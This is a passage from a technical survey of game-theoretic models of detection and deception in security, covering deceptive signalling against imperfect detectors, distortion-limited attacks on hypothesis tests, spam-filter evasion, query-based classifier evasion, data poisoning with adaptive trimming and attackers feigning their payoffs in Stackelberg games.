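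The balance between the two error rates affects how often senders tell the truth. Suppose a receiver believes a message unless the alarm goes off. With d = 90% and f = 30%, a lie fools this receiver 10% of the time, when the alarm misses it, while a true message misleads the receiver 30% of the time because of false alarms. A sender who wants to deceive therefore does better by telling the truth. With d = 70% and f = 10%, the difference between d and f is the same, but lying works better, since a lie fools the receiver 30% of the time and a true message misleads it 10% of the time.

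Pawlick and colleagues call the first kind of detector aggressive and the second conservative. If both types matter equally to the receiver and the equilibrium is hybrid, 75% of messages are true with the first detector and 25% with the second. *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017) used an earlier version of the model and found that evidence forces senders to be truthful most of the time. The later theorem guarantees this only for aggressive detectors.

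A receiver who only wants to guess correctly should use neither. In the numerical experiments, the receiver did best for a fixed difference between d and f when the false alarm rate equaled the miss rate.

A better detector can even help the deceiver, in this case a defender using honeypots. When 10% of systems are honeypots, an intruder with a poor detector ignores it and attacks everything, which greatly harms the defender. An intruder with a good detector pays attention to it, and so holds back more often and attacks fewer production systems. At 40% honeypots this effect disappears, and the defender does best against the worst of the three detectors compared. Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders who use decoys shouldn't always try to remove every sign of them.

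All of these results assume that d and f are fixed. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019), which summarizes the model, describes the alarm's probabilities as outside both players' control. That assumption may be reasonable for a decoy program that the defender installs once and rarely changes. It is much less reasonable for an adaptive attacker, who can test different lies on a copy of the detector and use the one that sets off the alarm least often.

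## Detection from many observations: error rates against a limited attacker

One failed log-in is weak evidence against a user, and in the tests by Hu and colleagues every detector improved when it saw 15 messages instead of one. A defender who watches a long sequence of observations from one source and then makes a single decision can win by collecting more data if the attacker can change less than a certain share of the sequence, but no amount of data helps if the attacker can change more than that.

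### The source-identification game

*Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) describes a game in which an honest source and an attack source produce symbols from the same finite alphabet, such as heads and tails or the 256 brightness levels of a pixel. Each source draws its symbols independently, and the two sources have different probabilities. The attacker takes n symbols from the attack source and alters them to try to make the defender accept the sequence as honest. One application is forensics, where an analyst has to decide whether a particular camera took an image, and someone may have removed the traces it left.

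The players face three restrictions.

- The attacker has a distortion limit, which caps the average change per symbol. If replacing a symbol counts as a change of 1, a limit of 0.1 lets the attacker replace 10% of the symbols.
- The defender may use only the frequency of each symbol, not the order.
- The defender's false alarm rate must fall at least as fast as e^(−λn), for a chosen value of λ.

The game is zero-sum, with the miss rate as the attacker's payoff. Barni and Tondi restrict the detector to tests that ignore the order of the symbols, because they consider the full game too hard to solve. Without an attacker, this restriction would not weaken the detector, because the symbols are independent. But an attacker's alterations can leave traces in the order, for example if the attacker changes only the start of the sequence.

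They measure success by the error exponent ε, which describes how fast misses become rarer as observations accumulate:

ε = limit of −ln(miss rate) / n as n grows.

For large n, the miss rate is then roughly e^(−εn). If ε is zero, the miss rate doesn't shrink exponentially. A pair of strategies is an asymptotic equilibrium if neither player can improve the exponent by changing only their own strategy.

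### A rule that is best against every attack

Write P for the observed frequencies, H for the honest probabilities and D(P, H) for the Kullback–Leibler distance between them. The defender's best rule is to accept the sequence as honest if

D(P, H) < λ − k × ln(n + 1) / n,

where k is the number of symbols in the alphabet. The correction on the right vanishes as n grows.

The false alarm limit alone determines this rule. Honest data produce frequencies P with a probability of roughly e^(−n × D(P, H)). If D(P, H) is clearly below λ, flagging P would by itself break the limit, so every permitted rule has to accept P. The defender can flag all frequencies with D(P, H) above λ, because there are too few of them for their probabilities to add up to much more than e^(−λn). For example, n coin flips have 2ⁿ possible sequences but only n + 1 possible counts of heads.

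The best rule therefore flags everything that the limit allows. Any other permitted rule accepts every sequence that this one accepts, and possibly more, so it misses at least as many attacks however the attacker alters the data. This makes the rule a dominant strategy, which is stronger than a Nash equilibrium strategy because the defender doesn't have to predict what the attacker will do, or even know the attack source's probabilities. The attacker's best response is to move the frequencies as close to the honest ones as the distortion limit allows.

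"Best" here refers only to the exponent and only to rules based on frequencies. The result can also be of little use for short sequences. For a coin with λ = 0.02, the correction is larger than λ until n reaches about 650, so with fewer flips the rule as written would accept nothing.

### A coin example

Suppose honest data show heads 50% of the time and attack data 70%. The defender holds the false alarm rate at about 5% instead of shrinking it, which is the most favorable case for catching attacks. As n grows, the defender can flag any sample with noticeably more than 50% heads.

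If the attacker can't alter anything, a miss requires the attack source to produce about 50% heads by chance. The exponent is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.3) ≈ 0.087.

An attacker who can change 10% of the flips needs only a sequence with 60% heads, which is much more common. The exponent falls to

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 0.023,

so the defender needs nearly four times as many observations for the same miss rate. An attacker who can change 20% of the flips can turn a typical attack sequence into a typical honest one, and the exponent is zero.

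The effect is similar at realistic sample sizes. The table gives approximate miss rates for a defender who flags 112 or more heads in 200 flips, or 424 or more in 800.

| Flips the attacker can change | Miss exponent | Miss rate, 200 flips | Miss rate, 800 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.087 | 0.001% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 0.023 | 10% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 0 | 96% | 97% |

A defender who also wants false alarms to become rarer as the number of flips n grows has to accept sequences that look more suspicious. If the false alarm rate must fall as fast as e^(−0.02n), the defender has to accept sequences with up to about 60% heads. An attacker who can change slightly more than 10% of the flips can then avoid detection, whereas a defender with a fixed false alarm rate could withstand any attacker limited to changing less than 20%.

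### The limit beyond which data stop helping

In *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, Barni and Tondi (2014) define the security margin as the largest distortion at which the defender can still make both error rates shrink exponentially, however slowly. They prove that it equals the earth mover's distance between the two sources, which is the smallest average change per symbol that turns one distribution into the other.

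For two coins, the distance is the difference between their shares of heads, here 0.2. With more than two symbols, it also depends on how far each symbol has to move. Suppose the symbols are brightness levels and attack data look like honest data with every pixel three levels brighter. The security margin is then an average of three levels per pixel, because darkening every pixel by three levels makes the attack data look like honest data.

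Letting the defender look at the order of the flips wouldn't raise the limit in the coin example. An attacker can turn each head into a tail with probability 2/7, which changes 20% of the flips on average. The probability of heads falls to 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5, and the flips remain independent. The altered data then have the same distribution as honest data, so no detector can tell them apart.

### An attacker who also alters honest data

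Some attackers also want to cause false alarms. One might remove a camera's traces from one image and plant them in another, or flood an intrusion detector with suspicious but harmless traffic until its operators stop responding. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) extends the game to an attacker who can alter both honest sequences and attack sequences, with a separate limit for each.

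The defender still has a dominant strategy if it must keep false alarms below a limit under the worst possible alteration. It has to accept every sequence that could be a slightly altered honest one. If the measure of alteration behaves like an ordinary distance, only the sum of the attacker's limits on changing honest data and attack data matters. In the coin example, an attacker who can change 10% of the flips in each does as much harm as one who can change 20% of the attack data alone, and the exponent is zero. With 5% in each, the exponent is 0.023, the same as for 10% of the attack data alone.

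Squared error grows with the square of the distance moved, so an attacker gains by being able to shift both honest and attack values. Moving honest values up by 1 and attack values down by 1 closes a gap of 2 with a squared error of 1 on each side. Closing the same gap from one side would take a squared error of 4.

In this version the attacker also has a dominant strategy, which requires no knowledge of the sources or the detector's threshold. The attacker lists the kinds of alteration possible within the limit, picks one at random, and then picks at random among the sequences it could produce. For 200 flips and at most 20 changes, a kind of alteration is a number of heads turned into tails and a number of tails turned into heads. There are at most 231 such combinations, so the attacker picks the most useful one with a probability of at least 1 in 231. As n grows, the number of combinations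 rises much more slowly than any exponential, so the random choice doesn't affect the exponent. At 200 flips, though, it could make the attack many times less successful than turning 20 heads into tails, so an attacker who knows that honest data contain fewer heads would do better to make that change directly.

If the defender minimizes a weighted sum of misses and false alarms instead of fixing a limit on false alarms, it no longer has a dominant strategy. Tondi and colleagues still find an equilibrium, because the defender can predict that the attacker will use the random strategy and respond to it. The defender's resulting rule depends on the attack source's probabilities. The security margin is the same in both versions of the game.

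### Learning the honest frequencies from a sample

Defenders rarely know the honest probabilities exactly. In Barni and Tondi's main game, the defender has only a reference sample from the honest source and tests whether a new sequence could have come from the same source. The defender pools the two sequences, measures how far each one's frequencies are from the pooled frequencies, and adds the two distances, weighting each by its sequence's length.

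Suppose the new sequence has 60% heads and an equally long reference sample has 50%. The pooled share is 55%, and the measure of suspicion is about 0.010, compared with 0.020 if the defender knew that the honest share was 50%. The measure approaches 0.020 as the reference sample gets longer. If the reference sample is much shorter than the new sequence, it approaches zero and the defender accepts everything.

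For any given λ, the attacker can therefore disguise a wider range of sources than when the defender knows the honest probabilities. But Barni and Tondi prove that the security margin doesn't change, because it describes the limit as λ approaches zero.

It does shrink if the attacker can tamper with the reference sample. *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (Barni and Tondi, 2017) assumes that the defender knows what share of the sample may be fake but not which observations. The defender's false alarm guarantee has to hold for every honest source and every possible corruption. A later section covers the poisoning of trained models.

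Suppose the reference sample starts with 1,000 honest flips, 500 of them heads, and the attacker adds 200 fake heads. The defender sees 700 heads in 1,200 flips and knows that 200 flips are fake. The honest share of heads is 50% (500 in 1,000) if the fakes are all heads, and 70% (700 in 1,000) if they are all tails. The defender can't rule out either, so it has to accept sequences with 70% heads, and the attack data pass unaltered. If fakes made up 10% of the sample instead of one sixth, the security margin would fall from 0.2 to about 0.09.

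Replacing observations is more effective than adding them. If the attacker turns 100 of the 500 tails into heads, the defender sees 600 heads in 1,000 flips. The true number could be anywhere from 500 to 700, so corrupting 10% of the sample is enough. (The paper's separate formula for two coins gives 5%, but this conflicts with its general formula, which gives 10%.)

These thresholds apply to a defender who has no other evidence about which observations are genuine. Even a modest sample from a source the attacker can't reach would help distinguish 50% from 70%.

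### Attackers who pay for a disguise

A fixed limit treats the largest permitted change as free and anything beyond it as impossible. Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, instead let the attacker choose a probability distribution q from a given set, at a cost c(q):

attacker's payoff = miss rate − c(q).

The source then produces n independent observations from q. The defender minimizes the miss rate plus a weighted false alarm rate and gains nothing from the attacker's cost, so the game is not zero-sum. An equilibrium exists under mild conditions, but it may require randomized strategies.

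The paper's main theorem is that, with enough data, the error exponent is the same as if the attacker always used the lowest-cost distribution. Suppose that distribution is 80% heads, and each percentage point away from it costs 0.01. Moving to 75% then costs 0.05. With 10 flips, the move is worthwhile because it can raise the chance of evading detection by about 0.10. With 300 flips, it isn't, because the attacker is almost certain to be detected with either distribution. The exponent for a fair coin against 80% heads is about 0.05, and the computed equilibria approached this value as n rose to 300.

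The theorem requires every distribution available to the attacker to fall on the suspicious side of the threshold the defender would set against the lowest-cost one. Another of the paper's experiments violates this condition. The attacker could choose anything from 60% to 90% heads, where 90% had the lowest cost and each percentage point below it added 0.03. A test designed for 90% sets the threshold at about 73%. By moving to 70%, at an added cost of 0.6, the attacker would almost always evade that test, for a net gain of about 0.4. Because the defender has to guard against such moves, the error exponent was about 0.03 instead of 0.11.

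In this game, the errors always go to zero as the defender collects more data, even when the theorem's condition fails, because Yasodharan and Loiseau assume that the attacker can't copy the honest distribution exactly. If the attacker could make an exact copy at a cost well below 1, doing so would be worthwhile however much data the defender collected.

They also fix the number of observations in advance. In a sequential game, the defender can stop early when the evidence is clear or continue when it isn't. *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (2022) studies such games with more than two hypotheses, and credits Zhang and Zou with a sequential version of Yasodharan and Loiseau's model.

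### What does not carry over to images and text

The coin example works because the defender knows, or can estimate, how often honest data produce each symbol. But nobody knows the distribution of honest photographs or emails. Even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible values, so no sample could show how common each one is. The proofs also rely on the number of possible frequency counts growing slowly with n, which helps only when there are far more observations than symbols.

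A defender can reduce an image to a histogram of its brightness levels, which makes the alphabet small again. But neighboring pixels aren't independent, and a histogram ignores where pixels are. An attacker could restore a normal histogram and still leave obvious traces elsewhere in the image, which a detector that checks only the histogram would miss. Tondi and colleagues list continuous data, sources with memory, and statistics beyond simple frequencies as topics for further work.

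Some defenders also have too few observations. A bank can watch an account for months, but a classifier that receives one altered image has only one observation, because the image's pixels are not independent observations of the attacker.

A distortion limit is also hard to choose for text. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rephrasing a whole spam message, as in Josten and Weis's tests, can leave its meaning intact.

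## When payoffs and knowledge are uncertain

A defender often has to guess how far an attacker can distort an input, or how much disguising it reduces the attacker's payoff. Most of the models so far treat these facts as known. In most equilibrium models, both sides' payoffs and options are common knowledge, meaning that every player knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. The 2004 spam filter, for example, required the defender to know how much a delivered message was worth to the spammer and how much each changed word reduced the spammer's payoff.

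### The case against common knowledge

Rios Insua and colleagues object that people in a security conflict try to hide this information. How much the players need to know depends on the order of play. In a Stackelberg game, the defender needs to know the attacker's aims, but an attacker who sees the detector doesn't need to know the defender's. In a simultaneous game, both need to know each other's aims.

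Small errors in the assumed payoffs can make an equilibrium's predictions wrong. In the two-input example, the detector flags the high-reward input half the time, and attackers send it 60% of the time because detection lowers their payoff by exactly 4. If the true reduction is 3.9, they will always send the high-reward input, and if it is 4.1, they never will. The defender's loss hardly changes, rising from 2.2 to 2.25 in the first case and staying at 2.2 in the second. The equilibrium strategy can therefore be a good choice for the defender even when the equilibrium predicts attackers' behavior poorly. Poor predictions are a problem for a filter that uses them to work out what a message looked like before the spammer altered it.

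### Several types of attacker

One approach is to model the uncertainty as a Bayesian game, in which the defender assigns a probability to each type of attacker.

*Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) covers regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. The learner has a probability distribution over the parameters of the adversary's goal, which conflicts with the learner's own but need not be its exact opposite. The paper gives conditions under which the game has a single Bayesian equilibrium.

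*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) does the same for the classification game. Suppose half the attackers in the two-input example have established accounts and lose 4 if detected, while the other half have newer accounts and lose 2. If the detector flags the high-reward input half the time, the first group earns 1 from either input. The second group earns 2 from the high-reward input, so it always sends that input. The defender loses an average of 1.5 to attackers and 1.2 to false alarms, or 2.7 in total. It would lose 3 by flagging nothing and 3.4 by always flagging the high-reward input.

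Flagging half the time is the best choice unless attackers with newer accounts make up more than 80% of the total, in which case the defender should flag nothing. The defender therefore only needs to know whether the true share is above 80%.

With more inputs and types, Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the defender needs one number for each type: G, the average payoff that the detector lets that type earn. Let U be what a type gains from an input if the detector misses it and D what it loses if the detector flags it. The probability of flagging the input is then the largest value, across all types, of

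(U − G) / (U + D),

or zero if every value is negative. This is the lowest probability that keeps every type's payoff from rising above its G. Unlike in the original classification game, the loss from detection can vary between inputs, so the model also covers attackers who earn nothing when the detector stops them.

Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate this with 284,807 card transactions by European cardholders, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They replaced the real frauds with a simulated fraudster who gains the transaction's amount if it goes through and nothing otherwise. Blocking an honest transaction costs the bank a fraction ℓ of its amount. Under the formula, the bank flags a transaction of amount A with probability 1 − G/A if A is above G, and never otherwise. The fraudster earns G on average from any transaction above G, and so has no reason to prefer one such amount over another.

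The bank finds G by weighing two costs. Raising G by €1 loses it €1 per fraud but saves ℓ euros on every honest transaction above G. The two balance when the share of honest transactions above G is

0.00172 / (0.99828 × ℓ).

When ℓ is 0.6%, that share is about 29% and the detector flags a €700 transaction about 90% of the time, so G is around €70. When ℓ is 7.4%, the share is about 2% and the detector flags the same transaction only about 10% of the time, so G is around €630.

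The defender can estimate these numbers from labeled data without knowing how often honest users produce each input or how common each type is. As the sample grows, the chance of finding an exactly optimal strategy approaches 1 exponentially fast. A defender without past data can learn G while the detector is running, but only if it finds out after each decision which type of attacker, if any, sent the input. Banks, for example, often learn from customers that a transaction was fraudulent, but probably not which type of attacker made it.

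Rios Insua and colleagues object to Bayesian games because the standard solution still assumes that the probabilities of the types are common knowledge, which means attackers know what the defender believes about them. This objection has less force against Roussillon and Loiseau's detector because, as in the original classification game, its guarantee doesn't depend on what attackers believe. The objection still applies to games without that guarantee, such as the regression game.

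### Simulating the attacker's decision

Rios Insua and colleagues prefer adversarial risk analysis to searching for an equilibrium. The defender treats the attacker's decision as a random event and estimates its probabilities by simulation. Naveiro and colleagues used this method to build a spam filter.

1. From mail that nobody has tampered with, estimate how common spam is and how likely each message is among spam and among honest email.
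2. When a message x′ arrives, list every original x that a spammer could have turned into it, including x′ itself.
3. For each original, draw a simulated spammer at random, with a gain from delivery, a loss from detection, a cost per changed word, an attitude to risk, and a belief about how likely the filter is to catch each possible version. Work out which version this spammer would send.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000. The share of simulated spammers who turn x into x′ is the weight w(x → x′).
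5. Calculate the probability of x′ among spam as

P(x′ | spam) = sum of w(x → x′) × P(x | spam) over all the originals,

then block the message if blocking has the higher expected payoff.

In the 2004 filter, every weight was 0 or 1, because the defender knew for certain what each spammer would do.

The three-word example shows the effect of weights in between. Spammers whose message contains only "free" can add "agenda". Suppose one simulated spammer earns 20 from a delivered message, pays 3 per word and thinks that "agenda" would lower the chance of detection from 50% to 40%. Adding it would gain 2 on average but cost 3, so this spammer leaves the message alone. Another pays 1 per word and expects the chance to fall from 80% to 30%, so adding the word is worthwhile. Suppose 600 of 1,000 simulated spammers add it.

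Messages with "free" alone then make up 28.8% × 0.4 = 11.5% of spam, and those with "free" and "agenda" make up 3.2% + 28.8% × 0.6 = 20.5%. The filter can also calculate that about 84% of the spam with both words started out with "free" alone. Each combination appears in 4.5% of honest email, so the odds of spam are 2.6 and 4.6. Both odds are below the threshold of 5.5, so the filter passes both kinds of message. It still blocks anything with "free" and "prize".

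The table compares this filter's average payoff per email with those of the two earlier filters, depending on how many of the spammers who could benefit from adding "agenda" do so.

| Filter | None add it | 60% add it | All add it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (blocks "free" alone) | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 2004 adversary-aware (blocks "free" with "agenda") | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Risk analysis with weight 0.6 (blocks neither) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

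The risk-analysis filter catches only 48% of spam. It does well in the table because it blocks 1% of legitimate email instead of 5.5%, and each wrongly blocked message carries a large penalty.

### Results on spam

Naveiro and colleagues tested their filter on three public collections, with naive Bayes as the plain filter. The simulated spammer could add one or two words to each spam message.

| Collection | Words added | Plain filter: misses | Plain filter: false alarms | Risk analysis: misses | Risk analysis: false alarms |
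|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1 | 50% | 7% | 18% | 2% |
| Spambase | 2 | 60% | 7% | 19% | 4% |
| Enron-Spam | 2 | 100% | 28% | 31% | 13% |
| Ling-Spam | 2 | 100% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

(For one added word, the paper prints the plain filter's false alarm rate as 68%, which is incompatible with its accuracy. The correct figure is about 7%.)

The risk-analysis filter correctly classified 91.9% of mail attacked by adding one word, compared with 88.6% for naive Bayes on unattacked mail. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, for the same reason as in the 2004 experiments.

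These conditions favored the filter, since the simulated spammer's gains and costs were the averages of the distributions that the filter used. The test with wrong assumptions about the spammer is more informative. In that test, this filter lost less accuracy than the game-theoretic one. Its accuracy stayed above 89%, and above 87% when the errors followed a different distribution from the one it assumed. But when the spammer behaved almost as predicted, a filter that assumed a wide range of behavior did worse than one that assumed a narrow range.

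The other drawback is computing time. The filter runs a separate simulation for every possible original, and with n words and no limit on changes, there are up to 2ⁿ originals. Checking a random half of them typically halved the time and reduced accuracy only from 91.9% to 90.5%. Checking a tenth reduced it to 84.1%, still better than the plain filter's 76.1%.

### When the defender's beliefs are wrong

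The spammer's belief about the chance of detection is the hardest input to specify. That belief depends on the filter, which depends on what the defender expects spammers to do, which depends on what the defender thinks spammers believe about the filter. Rios Insua and colleagues suggest following this chain until the defender has no more information, then using a noninformative distribution. Naveiro and colleagues stop at the first step and assume that the spammer's estimate is centered on the filter's own probability that the message is spam, with some spread around it.

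An equilibrium avoids this endless chain because it requires each side's beliefs to match what the other side does. Risk analysis has no such requirement, so a game theorist can object that the defender's beliefs may be wrong and that an attacker can exploit the mistake. In the three-word example, a defender who expects 90% of spammers to add "agenda" will block "free" with "agenda" and pass "free" alone. Even without knowing the defender's beliefs, spammers can discover this with a few test messages and stop adding "agenda", which reduces the defender's payoff to 0.21.

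The filter that blocks neither combination yields at least 0.43 whatever spammers do, and no other filter or random mix of filters guarantees as much. A game theorist would choose it without assuming anything about how spammers behave. The defender who believed in a weight of 0.6 chose the same filter, but only because 0.6 lies between 0.14 and 0.75, the range in which passing both combinations is best.

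Roussillon and Loiseau's guarantee still requires the right payoffs for every type of attacker, and a type that the defender left off the list could earn more than any of the limits allow. Choosing the guarantee can also lower the defender's payoff, since a defender who correctly expected every spammer to add "agenda" would earn 0.50 instead of 0.43. Risk analysis therefore makes most sense for a defender who has good evidence about how attackers behave and a way to notice when they change. If the defender knows what attackers want but not what they will do, a guaranteed payoff makes more sense.

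### How many queries an attacker needs

Attackers are usually uncertain about the detector as well. Lowd and Meek asked how much an attacker has to learn about a classifier to evade it without straying far from the message the attacker would ideally send. The attacker starts with one message that the classifier flags and one that it passes, and can submit any other message and see the decision. The attacker tries to find a message that passes and departs from the ideal one by little more than necessary. This can take much less information than copying the whole classifier.

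Lowd and Meek count an attack as feasible if the number of queries grows at most polynomially with the number of features and the description length of the classifier and the two starting inputs. They prove that attacks on linear classifiers, including naive Bayes, are feasible in two cases.

| Features | Attacker's costs | What the attacker can find |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | A price per unit of change, which can differ between features | A disguise within a factor of 1 + ε of the cheapest, for any ε above zero |
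| Present or absent | The same price for every change | A disguise that costs at most twice the cheapest |

With continuous features, halving the error tolerance ε adds only about one query per feature. With words that are present or absent, if the smallest disguise that works takes 5 changes, the attacker is sure to find one that takes at most 10. The attacker can do this without finding out whether a particular word ever affects the decision, a problem that Lowd and Meek prove is NP-hard.

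Other classifiers can resist this kind of search. Suppose a classifier checks each message for 30 words and passes only two of the roughly one billion possible combinations. An attacker who knows one of the two can find the other only by luck or by trying an enormous number of messages. However, such a classifier would be useless for email because it would block nearly every message.

Lowd and Meek trained two linear spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages, using more than 250,000 features, and then attacked them. An attacker who tried 1,000 English words did almost as well as one who tried 23,000. Lowd and Meek judged the number of queries reasonable for a real spammer, who can send many at once.

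Keeping a linear filter secret therefore only delays an attacker who can test it freely. But a polynomial number of queries can still be large, and a defender can make queries harder to send, for example by closing the accounts that send them. The theorems also assume that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, which may not hold if the defender adds noise or retrains it.

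### People trying to evade a filter

Both the query model and the equilibrium models assume that attackers look for the smallest change that evades detection. *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion* (Ke, Li and Vorobeychik, 2016) tested how people try to do this. Its 265 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, completed 482 tasks. In each task, a participant saw a spam or phishing email and had 20 attempts to rewrite it so that it got past a filter while staying close to the original. The first five attempts were for practice. After each attempt, participants learned whether the filter had blocked the message and, if not, their score. They earned between $1 and $5 per task, depending on their best score.

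The filter was a naive Bayes classifier that used 500 words and was about 91% accurate. On some randomly chosen tasks, Ke and colleagues reversed each of its decisions with 10% probability. They also varied the scoring, either penalizing every changed feature or allowing synonyms and changes of one or two letters without penalty. Participants knew none of these details. The table shows average scores on a scale from 10 for the worst submission on a task to 100 for the best.

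| | Every change penalized | Substitutions free | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 24.0 | 30.1 | 26.9 |
| 10% of decisions reversed | 20.0 | 20.6 | 20.3 |

Noise reduced scores by about a quarter. The filter blocked 77% of submissions without noise and 82% with it, but this difference probably understates the effect. When a filter blocks most submissions, randomly reversing its decisions lets through more messages than it stops, so if people had written the same messages in both conditions, noise would have reduced the share blocked to about 72%. If the 82% counts decisions after the reversals, the filter without noise would have blocked about 90% of the messages that people wrote in the noisy condition. Noise made it much harder for people to learn what worked. Each earlier reversal multiplied the odds that a later submission would fail by about 1.5.

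Participants were far from optimal, averaging a score of 27 without noise on a task where someone had reached 100. The standard model predicts as few changes as possible, but participants made nearly 48 edits per submission. Synonyms made up less than 3% of edits, even though half of the scoring rules didn't penalize them, while changes of one or two characters made up more than 45%, including many deliberate misspellings. After several failures in a row, participants spent less time on the next attempt, whereas a careful player would probably have spent more.

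The gap is largest in the noisy condition. A participant who knew about the noise could have submitted the original email unchanged every time. If each reversal was independent, every attempt had a 10% chance of getting through with a perfect score, and the chance of at least one success in 15 scored attempts was 79%. So noise that confuses a person with 20 attempts may help a spammer who can send a million copies. Ke and colleagues recommend a small amount of noise but acknowledge that it reduces accuracy. At the 10% level in their experiment, a filter would also block about a tenth of the honest email it would otherwise deliver, which few users would accept.

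They also found that evasion was harder when the filter's list covered more of the words in the original email. Covering more words has no such drawback for a single message. Engineers often remove features that add little accuracy on past data, which may leave a spammer more words to use freely.

Ke and colleagues used paid volunteers because they couldn't recruit enough real spammers, and they assumed that people evade filters mostly by hand. Josten and Weis's tests with automatic rephrasing suggest that language models have weakened that assumption. Ke and colleagues also used the experiment to train a model that predicts which words a participant will change next. Risk analysis needs this kind of forecast, which is based on behavior instead of assumed payoffs. In simulation, the model gave average scores of 29.9 without noise and 20.8 with noise, close to the real averages of 26.9 and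 20.3. A defender could use a model like this in place of the simulated spammers who always choose their best option, provided that the people it learned from resemble the attackers.

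## Deception during training: poisoned data, feigned preferences and backdoors

A defender who learns from other people's data or behavior can be misled before making any decisions. An attacker can slip false points into the training data, act for a while as if it had different aims, or supply a finished model with hidden behavior.

### Poisoned data and the cutoff

A common defense against poisoning is trimming. The collector measures how far each data point lies from the rest and discards everything beyond a cutoff. An attacker who knows the cutoff can place false points just inside it.

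Fu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks*, model data poisoning as a game. The attacker chooses how extreme to make the false points, and the collector chooses the cutoff beyond which to discard data. Extreme points do more damage if the collector keeps them. A stricter cutoff removes more of them but also discards more genuine data, so false alarms hurt the collector, as they do the defender in the classification game. Attackers can coordinate, and they know the previous round's cutoff.

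Suppose that extreme poison does damage of 10 if it survives trimming and mild poison does 2, and that heavy trimming lowers the collector's payoff by 6 and light trimming by 1. Heavy trimming removes both kinds of poison. The table lists the attacker's payoff first.

| | Light trimming | Heavy trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Mild poison | 2, −3 | 0, −6 |
| Extreme poison | 10, −11 | 0, −6 |

(Fu and colleagues' own table appears to have the wrong signs for extreme poison with light trimming.)

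If the two sides play once, the attacker's best response to light trimming is extreme poison, so the collector trims heavily and loses 6. Both would do better with mild poison and light trimming. Fu and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, although here the collector would trim lightly if it could be sure of mild poison.

Repeating the game makes the better outcome possible. The collector trims lightly as long as the quality of the incoming data stays above a set level, and switches permanently to heavy trimming once it drops. Fu and colleagues call this strategy tit-for-tat, although standard tit-for-tat would return to light trimming if the quality recovered. The strategy requires a game with no known end. If both sides knew which round was the last, the attacker would use extreme poison in that round, the collector would trim heavily in anticipation, and the threat of heavy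 trimming would no longer deter the attacker in earlier rounds either.

The quality check can also miss an attack. Let p be the chance that extreme poison goes unnoticed in a round, and let each round be worth d times as much to the attacker as the one before. The attacker holds back if restraint reduces its payoff per round by less than a share

d(1 − p) / (1 − dp).

With d = 0.9, the attacker will sacrifice up to 82% of its payoff if the check misses half of all attacks, up to 47% if it misses nine in ten, and none if it misses all of them.

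False alarms are the other weakness. Data quality varies by chance, especially when honest users add random noise to their answers to protect their privacy. Over enough rounds, a chance drop will set off heavy trimming even against an attacker who holds back. Fu and colleagues therefore propose an "elastic" strategy, which shifts the cutoff a little after each round in response to the attacker's last move. They assume that the game obeys the principle of least action, as a mechanical system does, and derive that both sides' payoffs will oscillate like weights on a spring. In their experiments, however, the rules settle down. With a nominal cutoff at the 90th percentile and the stronger of their two responses, the cutoff ends up near the 87th percentile and the poison near the 86th, just inside it.

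They tested the strategies on a small public data set with an attack ratio of 40%, using a support vector machine.

| Collector's strategy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No poison in the data | 96.8% |
| No trimming | 95.5% |
| Fixed cutoff, poison spread over the top tenth | 95.1% |
| Fixed cutoff, poison just inside it | 94.9% |
| Tit-for-tat | 96.1% |
| Elastic, weak response | 95.6% |
| Elastic, strong response | 95.7% |

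Fixed cutoffs did worse than no defense because they discarded useful data. Tit-for-tat recovered about half of the accuracy lost to poison, but the comparison favors it because the attacker facing tit-for-tat held back, as the equilibrium predicts, while the attacker facing no defense put its poison at the 99th percentile. In separate tests on clustering, not trimming worked best when poison made up no more than 1% of the data.

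Fu and colleagues also conclude that attackers who depart from the equilibrium gain less, but their figures are inconclusive. Poison made up 23% of the remaining data when the attacker departed furthest from the equilibrium, and 14% to 18% when the attacker kept to it.

In this game the collector can tell that a batch of data has become worse, but not which points are false. So it needs a measure of quality that the attacker can't distort, much as the defender in the coin example needed a reference sample that the attacker couldn't reach.

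### An opponent who feigns other payoffs

A defender who commits first may try to learn what the attacker wants by watching how the attacker responds to different strategies. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows how an attacker can exploit this by behaving like a different type of attacker.

In their example, an agency can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher attacks one. Black-market prices vary, so the poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B.

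| Agency patrols | Poacher attacks | Agency's payoff | Type A's payoff | Type B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against type A, the agency does best by patrolling area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher then earns 0 from either area. By the usual convention, an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, so the poacher attacks area 1 and the agency earns 0.5. Against type B, the agency does best by splitting its time equally between the two areas, and earns 0.

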